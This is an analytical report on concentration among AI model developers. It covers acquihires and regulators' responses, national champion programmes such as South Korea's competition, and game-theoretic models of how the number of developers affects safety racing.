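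Adept built agents that operate ordinary software for users, and investors had valued it at more than $1 billion. It said at the time that continuing its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for foundation models. Vipra and Korinek described this pressure, which affected Adept even though it had well-known founders and willing investors. Fridman notes that Adept's backers got their money back but made no profit.

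Analysis Group, a consulting firm, also lists Character.AI among the acquihires, although most of its staff stayed. Google wanted Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer. A test that counts how many people move would probably miss this deal, even though Character.AI lost the researchers it most needed to train competitive models.

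Two larger deals do not change the number of developers, because Scale AI prepares training data for other companies and Groq designs chips. In 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq and hired its leaders. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, discusses both deals as reverse acquihires. The deals may still matter for competition in data and chips.

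### What the authorities decided

The UK's CMA asked for comments on the Inflection deal in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry in July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Under British law, the test for a merger is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. An enterprise is a set of business activities and need not be a company. A team with relevant know-how can be enough to count as one, even without other assets, according to the CMA's summary of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. The CMA found that the deal was a merger because nearly all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft and the licence let them continue with the same plans there.

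The CMA cleared the merger because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many rivals, but it had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to retain new users. Competitors told the CMA that they felt little pressure from Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, and could copy its features if customers wanted them. None of the business customers who had looked at Inflection's models could name a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

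A purely numerical test would have cleared the deal too. Buying a start-up with half a per cent of the market cannot raise the HHI by the 100 points that American authorities look for, even if the buyer has all the rest:

2 × 0.5 × 99.5 = 99.5

Any case against an acquihire of this size therefore has to depend on what the start-up might have become. NAAG notes that American merger law allows such predictions. In 1974 the Supreme Court let a coal merger stand because the acquired company had too little uncommitted coal left to compete as strongly as its past sales suggested. By the same reasoning, a start-up's sales can understate its future strength. In a 2023 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the test maker Grail, an appeals court accepted a market definition that included cancer tests still in development.

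The evidence on Inflection is mixed. Investors had put in about $1.3 billion less than a year before the deal, and xAI's rise showed how fast a new, well-funded company could catch up. But the CMA saw internal documents and spoke to customers, which seems better evidence than the amount investors put in during a boom.

A court ruling on the same Illumina merger helped the companies in Europe. The European Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger because it transferred Inflection's market position to Microsoft, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review the deal directly, so seven member states asked it to step in. The EU's highest court then ruled in the Illumina case that a country cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, ThePrint reported, and the Commission made no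 decision. The German cartel office had thought a merger investigation was theoretically possible, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025), but did not pursue it.

The Commission has since encouraged eight countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, to use "call-in" powers, which let a national authority examine a deal below the usual thresholds (PYMNTS). These powers also let the countries refer such deals to the Commission.

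American authorities have mostly issued warnings. The FTC began investigating the Inflection deal in 2024, and its staff published a report on cloud companies' investments in AI developers in January 2025. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to check whether acquihires were attempts to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In February, several senators wrote to the FTC and the Department of Justice that these deals were "de facto mergers". In March, a senior FTC official argued that they clearly amounted to purchases of assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said they seemed designed only to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

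Little enforcement followed. In the first half of 2026, American agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology and AI deals, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), another law firm's review. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC had become better at finding acquihires before they closed, which matters because completed ones are hard to undo. The agency was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. Ferguson also called the market for language models "so competitive right now" that a company was more likely to buy a start-up's technology to improve its own products than to eliminate a rival.

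That may be right about motives, but customers can still end up with one fewer independent supplier even if Microsoft makes excellent use of Inflection's engineers. However, Microsoft also gained a stronger team for building its own models, which gave it an alternative to relying on OpenAI.

The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In the Inflection case, it had counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it influence over OpenAI. But in March 2025 the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

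### Mergers and retreats

The only full merger of a leading developer was between Elon Musk's own companies. His AI company, xAI, bought his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had no rival foundation model, so the number of developers stayed the same. The purchase mainly changed who pays for training, since xAI can now use SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites and the proceeds of its June share sale.

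A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would have gone further. Musk called it a good idea in October. On 3 December, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the companies were still working through the terms (EconoTimes, *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*, 2026). *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they ended the talks four days later, mainly because they could not agree on what each company was worth. The merged company would have been worth about $3.5 trillion. Musk controls more than 80 per cent of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla, where the deal needed support from more than half of all shares. This deal would not have changed the number of foundation model developers either, because Tesla does not sell a foundation model.

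Other developers left the frontier without a merger. Inflection's new management said in late 2024 that it would no longer try to match the next generation of the largest models. In 2025, 01.AI, the Chinese start-up that had ranked fourth at the end of 2023, turned to selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Apple, which trains models for its own devices, announced in January 2026 that the next generation would be based on Google's Gemini. These retreats are easy to miss because no authority reviews them and the company usually keeps its name. The reasons also differ. 01.AI could get a strong model for free, while Apple chose to buy one even though it could have afforded almost any training run.

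### Founders who leave large firms

People also leave large firms to found start-ups. A group of OpenAI's researchers and executives left to start Anthropic in 2021, and it is now ahead of OpenAI in revenue. The founders of Inflection and Character.AI had worked in Google's laboratories before they started those companies and were later hired by Microsoft and Google, respectively.

Later departures have had mixed results so far. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025. It has released models and ranked tenth on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, a little under a year behind the leader. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, planning to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By late 2025 it had released no model, and its chief executive, Daniel Gross, had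 left for Meta. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models but had not yet released one. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Reflection was in Epoch AI's top ten in September 2026.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company in August 2026 after 27 years (Ramesh (2026), *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On 2 December, Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and had a team of 43 (Dean (2026), *Our Seed Round*). It has shown early results to a small group of companies but has not announced a model release. It plans to run large numbers of automated experiments, first to improve its own machine-learning methods and later to help with chip design, drug discovery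 and other sciences.

Based on the estimates of Anthropic's training costs, $1.2 billion would pay for about five training runs of 10²⁶ operations. But if Discovery Loop spent all of the money on computing, and the same share of that on final runs as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, it would spend between $115 million and $270 million on them, enough for about one run of that size. Dean writes that the team is at least ten times as productive per person as what it has seen elsewhere, but doesn't say how it measured this.

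According to *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (Liu, 2026, in Chinese), Google tried to persuade the four founders to stay, then invested in their company and agreed to supply its cloud computing. Even though its founders left Google, the company still depends on Google for funding and computing, so counting it simply as another new developer overstates its independence.

Fridman warned that acquihires would make it harder for start-ups to attract staff and investors, who now have to worry that the founders will leave without them. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of launching, and more than 200 individuals invested. This is weak evidence against the warning, because few founders are as famous as Dean. A better test would be whether less famous founders can still raise money for training.

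### The start-ups of 2023, three years later

In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed five leading language-model laboratories that large technology companies had invested in but did not own.

| Laboratory in 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Still at the frontier |
| Anthropic | Still at the frontier, and listed on the stock market |
| Inflection AI | Microsoft hired its team, and the remaining company sells to businesses |
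| Cohere | Still trains its own models, behind the frontier |
| Hugging Face | Mainly hosts other developers' models, as it did in 2023 |

Two of the five start-ups still train frontier models. One was absorbed by a larger firm, and the company left behind is the only one of the five that clearly changed its business. Hugging Face has released its own models but was never mainly a developer. Excluding it would leave four start-ups, half of which still train frontier models.

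Adding Adept and Character.AI would raise the number absorbed to three out of seven, but it would exaggerate the rate, since they come to mind only because of their deals. A fairer check is Epoch AI's top ten from the end of 2023, half of which had dropped out by September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only start-ups among the five that stayed. The other three belong to large companies that can fund models with money from their other businesses.

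New companies have taken the place of many of the absorbed start-ups. Six of the ten leading developers in September 2026 were not part of a large technology company: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were on Vipra and Korinek's list, and Thinking Machines did not exist when they wrote it.

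## Developers backed by governments

All ten leading developers in September 2026 were American or Chinese, but several other governments are paying to have a developer of their own. A national champion is a developer that a government funds or favours so that the country has its own models, a goal politicians often call "sovereign AI". National champions complicate the forecast of consolidation, because a government can keep a developer going long after private investors would have stopped funding it.

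### Why governments pay

Governments usually back developers to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. The OECD warns that countries relying on imported AI are exposed to price rises, service interruptions, export controls and suppliers that reserve their best models for chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Park (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fears about access to foreign models had sped up the country's effort to control the systems that defend its critical infrastructure. In July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

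Governments also back developers because most models still don't support many of the world's languages, and perform much worse in others than in English. They have a financial reason too, since a country can raise its productivity with imported AI, but most of the profit from developing the models goes abroad.

Not all of these aims require a country to train a model from scratch. A ministry can adapt an open-weight model if it wants a better chatbot in its own language, or run downloaded weights on its own servers if it fears losing access. Earning money from exports means competing with the leading developers, which costs far more.

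### Forms of support

A grant is the simplest form of support, but the public gets no share of the profits if the developer succeeds. Governments can also provide computing power. Switzerland gave researchers at its two federal institutes of technology time on Alps, a national supercomputer. Canada agreed in December 2024 to put up to C$240 million towards computing for Cohere, a Toronto start-up. Public bodies can be customers too. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, sells models to government agencies as well as companies.

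Some governments buy shares in AI developers. Mistral, the French developer, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D* (2026) also lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, among the investors. Shares give the public part of any profit, but they also make a government part-owner of a company it regulates.

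### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 South Korea began a knockout competition to build a Korean model at least 95 per cent as good as the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. On the October leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reached 56, which was 95 per cent of the top score.

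The science ministry chose five teams and eliminated two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. It added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection. It eliminated Motif in August even though the start-up's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, the best result from outside the United States and China (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif had scored 47, while the three teams that went through scored 37 (Upstage), 35 (SK Telecom) and 31 (LG AI Research).

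The scoring rules explain part of this. The index counted for 25 points out of 100, and the published results are consistent with the ministry dividing each index score by four, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four points. The teams scored almost the same on a second set of benchmarks, which included Korean. SK Telecom came top with 13.4 points out of 15 and the average was 13.05, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Experts and users awarded the other 60 points, and the ministry said Motif had done worse on usability.

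*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores. But a government that wants Korean hospitals and factories to use a model has good reason to consider more than a foreign leaderboard. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that giving such rankings more weight would steer the national budget towards them (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

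Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. The ministry puts the rental cost at 40 billion won a team, or about $30 million (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). A B200 can perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A six-month training run on all of a team's chips, at 15 to 35 per cent of their capacity, would perform between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough for a strong model, since DeepSeek V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. But experiments would probably take most of that computing, so the final run would be much smaller unless the companies add chips of their own.

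The ministry has since decided that this is not enough. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a separate frontier project from March 2027, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data. Participating companies must match the money with private funds. The plan depends on a budget vote in December, and the lead developer would then be chosen by tender, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The government's total contribution would be about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one month of the third quarter.

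### Five programmes compared

| Country | Public support | Model | Distance from the frontier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Bpifrance, Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund hold shares | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral's best score is 20 points behind on the Epoch index, or about 17 months |
| Canada, now with Germany | Up to C$240m for computing, and perhaps part of another $3bn | Cohere's Command series | Outside the top ten developers on both indices |
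| South Korea | About 1,000 Nvidia chips per team, and $3.48bn planned from 2027 | Motif 3, no longer in the competition | Tenth-best model on the Artificial Analysis index in August |
| United Arab Emirates | A state-funded university | K2 Horizon 375B | 41 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Switzerland | Time on the Alps supercomputer | Apertus 70B | Outside the top ten developers on both indices |

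The Korean result is hard to compare with the others. Motif's score of 47 would have put it in the top ten developers on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when 30 was enough for tenth place, yet no Korean developer was on that list. Artificial Analysis may have made its tests harder after August or left the Korean models off the later list. Either way, Motif's 47 should not be compared with October's 59.

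### What became of Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Aleph Alpha was Germany's best hope for a frontier developer in 2023. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief from 中财网, reports that the company has since moved from frontier models to software that connects AI to a customer's systems, and that its 2023 revenue was less than €1 million. Aleph Alpha still makes small language models. It had raised about $126 million in venture funding, roughly half the middle estimate for the cost of a single training run of 10²⁶ operations.

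On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, subject to regulators' approval. In practice Cohere is absorbing Aleph Alpha. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*), and Aleph Alpha's offices in Heidelberg will become a research centre. The new company will reportedly be worth $20 billion, almost three times Cohere's valuation a year earlier (Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). A consortium backed by the Canadian government may invest another $3 billion.

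The biggest confirmed investor is Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. It is putting in €500 million and will supply computing through its cloud business, StackIT. This makes it both an owner and a supplier, as Amazon is to Anthropic.

Cohere still trains its own models, but it is much smaller than the leaders. Its sales were running at about $240 million a year, or about 0.12 per cent of a $200 billion market. Anthropic took in that much every day or so in October. Even if Aleph Alpha's revenue has grown tenfold since 2023, the merger would raise the HHI by only about a thousandth of a point. But a German ministry that wanted a German supplier has lost one. Cohere (2026) has promised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and continued investment in both countries.

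### Whose weights, chips and cloud

Some national champions have built on models from other countries. In 2025 the start-up Sarvam, which the Indian government had chosen to build a national model, released a model adapted from one of Mistral's. The Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Horizon built an earlier model, K2 Think, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. South Korea forbids this. The ministry ruled out Naver Cloud in January after a dispute over its use of a Qwen component for processing images, and it has kept a minimum test of independence in later rounds.

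The clearest example of training from scratch is Apertus, which Swiss researchers released in September 2025 along with its weights, training data and code. They trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek V3. Apertus was nevertheless much weaker on general benchmarks, partly because its developers chose to cover more than 1,000 languages and to leave out text from websites that had opted out. But the gap also suggests that a public programme can obtain computing power more easily than it can obtain a leading company's methods.

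Mistral also trains its own models and says the new money will "significantly expand" its frontier research (Mistral, 2026). In Korea, SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

Nearly all of this work depends on Nvidia. The Korean government rents Nvidia's chips and plans to provide 10,000 more, Alps runs on them, and Nvidia promotes Mistral Large 3 as well suited to its servers. Upstage's work with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, is an exception. Backing a national champion therefore replaces dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. This is still an improvement for the buyer, because a foreign developer can close an account overnight, while installed chips keep working for years. Control of the cloud also matters. A German agency that runs Cohere's models on StackIT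 does not go through an American cloud company.

### Do champions prevent consolidation?

Champions add to the number of developers but have very little effect on concentration. Even if one caught up with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the four split the frontier market equally, the market would still be highly concentrated by American standards, with an HHI of 2,500.

Governments have also been consolidating their own developers. South Korea planned from the start to reduce five teams to two. For the frontier project, it is considering a single special-purpose company that would bring in the country's best developers. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said companies in the competition had told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require pooling developers this way. This is Vipra and Korinek's argument from economies of scale, applied to one country. Canada's money may also go into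 a company formed by a merger.

A better argument for national champions is that they keep the skills to train models in more places. Aleph Alpha did not remain a frontier developer, and none of the five programmes has yet had to survive long without public money or a rich backer, so it is hard to say how many champions would last on their own.

### Bargaining power or duplication

A government-backed developer can be useful to a buyer even if its model is not the best. Suppose a ministry would get $10 million a year of value from a foreign frontier model and $6 million from a domestic one that costs $1 million a year to run. Without the domestic model, the foreign developer could charge up to $10 million a year. With it, the ministry could switch and get a net benefit of $5 million, so the foreign developer could charge at most $5 million.

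However, open-weight models already give the ministry this choice. If a downloaded Chinese model is worth $8 million and also costs $1 million to run, the foreign developer can charge at most $3 million whether or not the champion exists. The case for a champion then depends on whether the ministry trusts the Chinese model with sensitive work and expects Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. The ministry can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but they will fall behind newer models.

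Bae defends the Korean competition by arguing that many industries need a model that suits their budget, speed and security requirements, rather than a huge frontier model. The marketplace data from Demirer and colleagues support this, since most use went to weaker models.

Critics doubt that South Korea needs to pay for two programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to drop the national model as soon as a Korean frontier model exists (Lee 2026, in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The same reasoning applies to foreign frontier models that Korean companies can already buy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to consider upgrading existing models and to avoid paying for the same datasets twice.

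The duplication is worse across countries. Each programme pays for its own experiments, many of which repeat work whose results the leading developers have long known but not published. Sharing results, as the Swiss do by publishing everything, would reduce that cost, but a government that wants an industrial champion has little reason to share its methods.

Both readings can be tested by looking at who uses the models and why. The first services from the Korean competition are due on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). If Korean companies choose these models over Claude or a Qwen model, the programme has given them something that the market did not. If the users are mainly public agencies, and only because they have to be, the government has bought insurance against losing foreign suppliers and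 will have to keep paying for it as frontier models improve.

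## What race models say about the number of developers

Each national programme that succeeded would put another developer at the frontier. The main safety argument against having more developers is that they would race, cutting safety work or speeding up development for fear that a rival will get there first. Nobody can rerun the AI industry with three developers instead of ten, so most of the detailed reasoning about the number of developers comes from game theory. Researchers write down what each developer wants, then work out what happens if each chooses its best response to the others.

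### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome because the losers never finish their AI.

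Three numbers describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- μ is the weight of skill. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in skill usually decide the race.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

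In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team wants to change once every team has chosen it.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

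*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose from carelessness but just as much to gain. A team with seven equal rivals wins only one race in eight, so its own precautions seldom matter to it. Yet a small cut in safety is as likely to win it the race as it would be with fewer rivals.

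With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take no risk, four run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and eight run a 75 per cent risk. With μ = 4, eight teams take no risk. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving enmity has the same effect on risk as halving the number of teams.

Racing makes the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives each team's average payoff as the level of safety multiplied by [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*]. For four teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the average payoff is 0.31. If all four could commit to complete safety, it would be 0.63.

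### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when all teams know every team's skill. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| Weight of skill | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
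| 1 | 8 | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 3% | 22% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | 21% | 38% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own skill. They then act as an average team would, whereas a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks.

When each team knows only its own skill, strong teams stay careful and weak ones cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. Adding teams makes each weak team cut more corners, but it also makes it less likely that all the teams are weak. The second effect is why the risk falls from 5 to 3 per cent between two and four teams when skill has a weight of 4. By eight teams, the pressure to cut corners outweighs the better chance of a strong winner.

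When all skills are public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so overtaking would be worthwhile only if the leader were any safer. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), so extra teams always raise the risk by bringing the runner-up closer.

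Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that public information was usually less risky than private information. Public information can reveal that rivals are close, which leads them to cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less.

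### Does a larger field race harder?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In this model, the race is most dangerous with two players and becomes safer with each additional one, provided that no player values winning more than they fear a catastrophe.

The main difference between Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's is who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so the expected loss from being careless shrinks as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's, every player's technology comes into use, and the least restrained player determines the risk for everybody. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize worth *v*, which a player with looser restraints is more likely to win.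 A player that triggers a catastrophe always suffers from it, but the gain from loosening restraints shrinks as the number of players grows, because a small edge is less likely to beat many rivals.

If looser restraints raise the risk in a straight line, the lowest equilibrium risk with *N* players is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*)]

where α is how strongly the contest favours the leader. With *v* = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is about 7 per cent for two players and 5 per cent for four. With α = 30, two players run a 42 per cent risk for a prize worth a tenth of what they stand to lose.

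This reassuring result depends on the newcomers being like the existing players. Polborn also showed that the player who most wants to win sets the level of recklessness, because the others loosen their restraints to keep up. In the example with α = 3, adding a third player like the first two reduces the risk from 7 to 6 per cent, but adding one who values winning twice as much raises it to 11 per cent.

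A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so restraint has a direct cost that it lacked in the 2025 model. As more firms split a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused.

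Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. During the takeoff, Gan's term for the period when AI takes over AI research, each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

| Labs | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
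|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under one rule that binds them all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*q*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start helps and *q* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because each new rival is another lab to take the prize from. The threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a common rule it is 0.25 per cent.

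Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The results are therefore not estimates of the real risk. Gan also assumed that the danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the pressure on each one peaks at three labs and then eases, but total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five that Gan tested.

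The result also applies only to labs that keep their findings secret. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Open-weight releases fall far short of this because developers publish them after a delay and usually keep some methods secret.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with the same two firms acting together, and finds that competition can also make firms too slow to release. If testing before release is unreliable, each firm may wait to learn from what happens when the other releases its product to the public. If testing is reliable, the advantage of being first can push both to release too early. The danger of early release grows as their technologies become more alike.

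### Laggards and newcomers

A developer that is behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it catches up. A more capable and very hostile laggard takes the risk of deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up with the leader.

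A simplified version shows why a laggard might deploy despite the risk of disaster. Suppose that losing costs the laggard *e*, a disaster costs it 1, and waiting means certain defeat. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Deploying is better than waiting if *e* is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the laggard deploys if *e* is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent and the risk of disaster is the same, *e* has to be above 0.8.

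*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. People in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. A laboratory game leaves out the lawyers, boards and customers that restrain a company, so it is better evidence about motives than about what a developer would do.

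Newcomers may also take more risks because they are less well known. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that a well-known company suffers more than an unknown one when its model behaves badly. The incumbent therefore trains its model partly for safety, which lowers the model's performance somewhat, while the newcomer can train for performance alone. The paper represents both models with linear regression, a simple statistical method whose errors shrink with more data roughly as language models' errors do.

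In this model, a newcomer with a limited amount of data can outperform an incumbent with an unlimited amount. While the incumbent's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent has. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the amount the newcomer needs starts to rise more slowly, in proportion to the 0.75 power of the incumbent's dataset size, so a tenfold increase for the incumbent means only a 5.6-fold increase for the newcomer. Eventually the amount the newcomer needs stops rising.

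Pressure on the leading developers to be safer can therefore increase the number of developers, and the new ones will tend to be less careful. Legal thresholds that exempt smaller training runs could have the same effect. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its safety standard approaches the incumbent's. The advantage also depends on customers choosing by performance alone, so the newcomer would not have it with a hospital that wants a safe model.

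### Concentrated profits could speed development

Vipra and Korinek thought that fewer developers might race less. But they also argued that a monopolist earns more than competing firms and can spend the extra profit on more capable models, so having fewer developers would not necessarily slow progress.

Tadepalli's formula, which estimates research progress from staff and computing, roughly indicates how much a merger could speed up research. If four equal developers merged and kept all their staff and computers, the merged company's methods would improve four times as fast as each developer's had alone. The real gain would be smaller because developers already learn from one another's papers, models and former employees.

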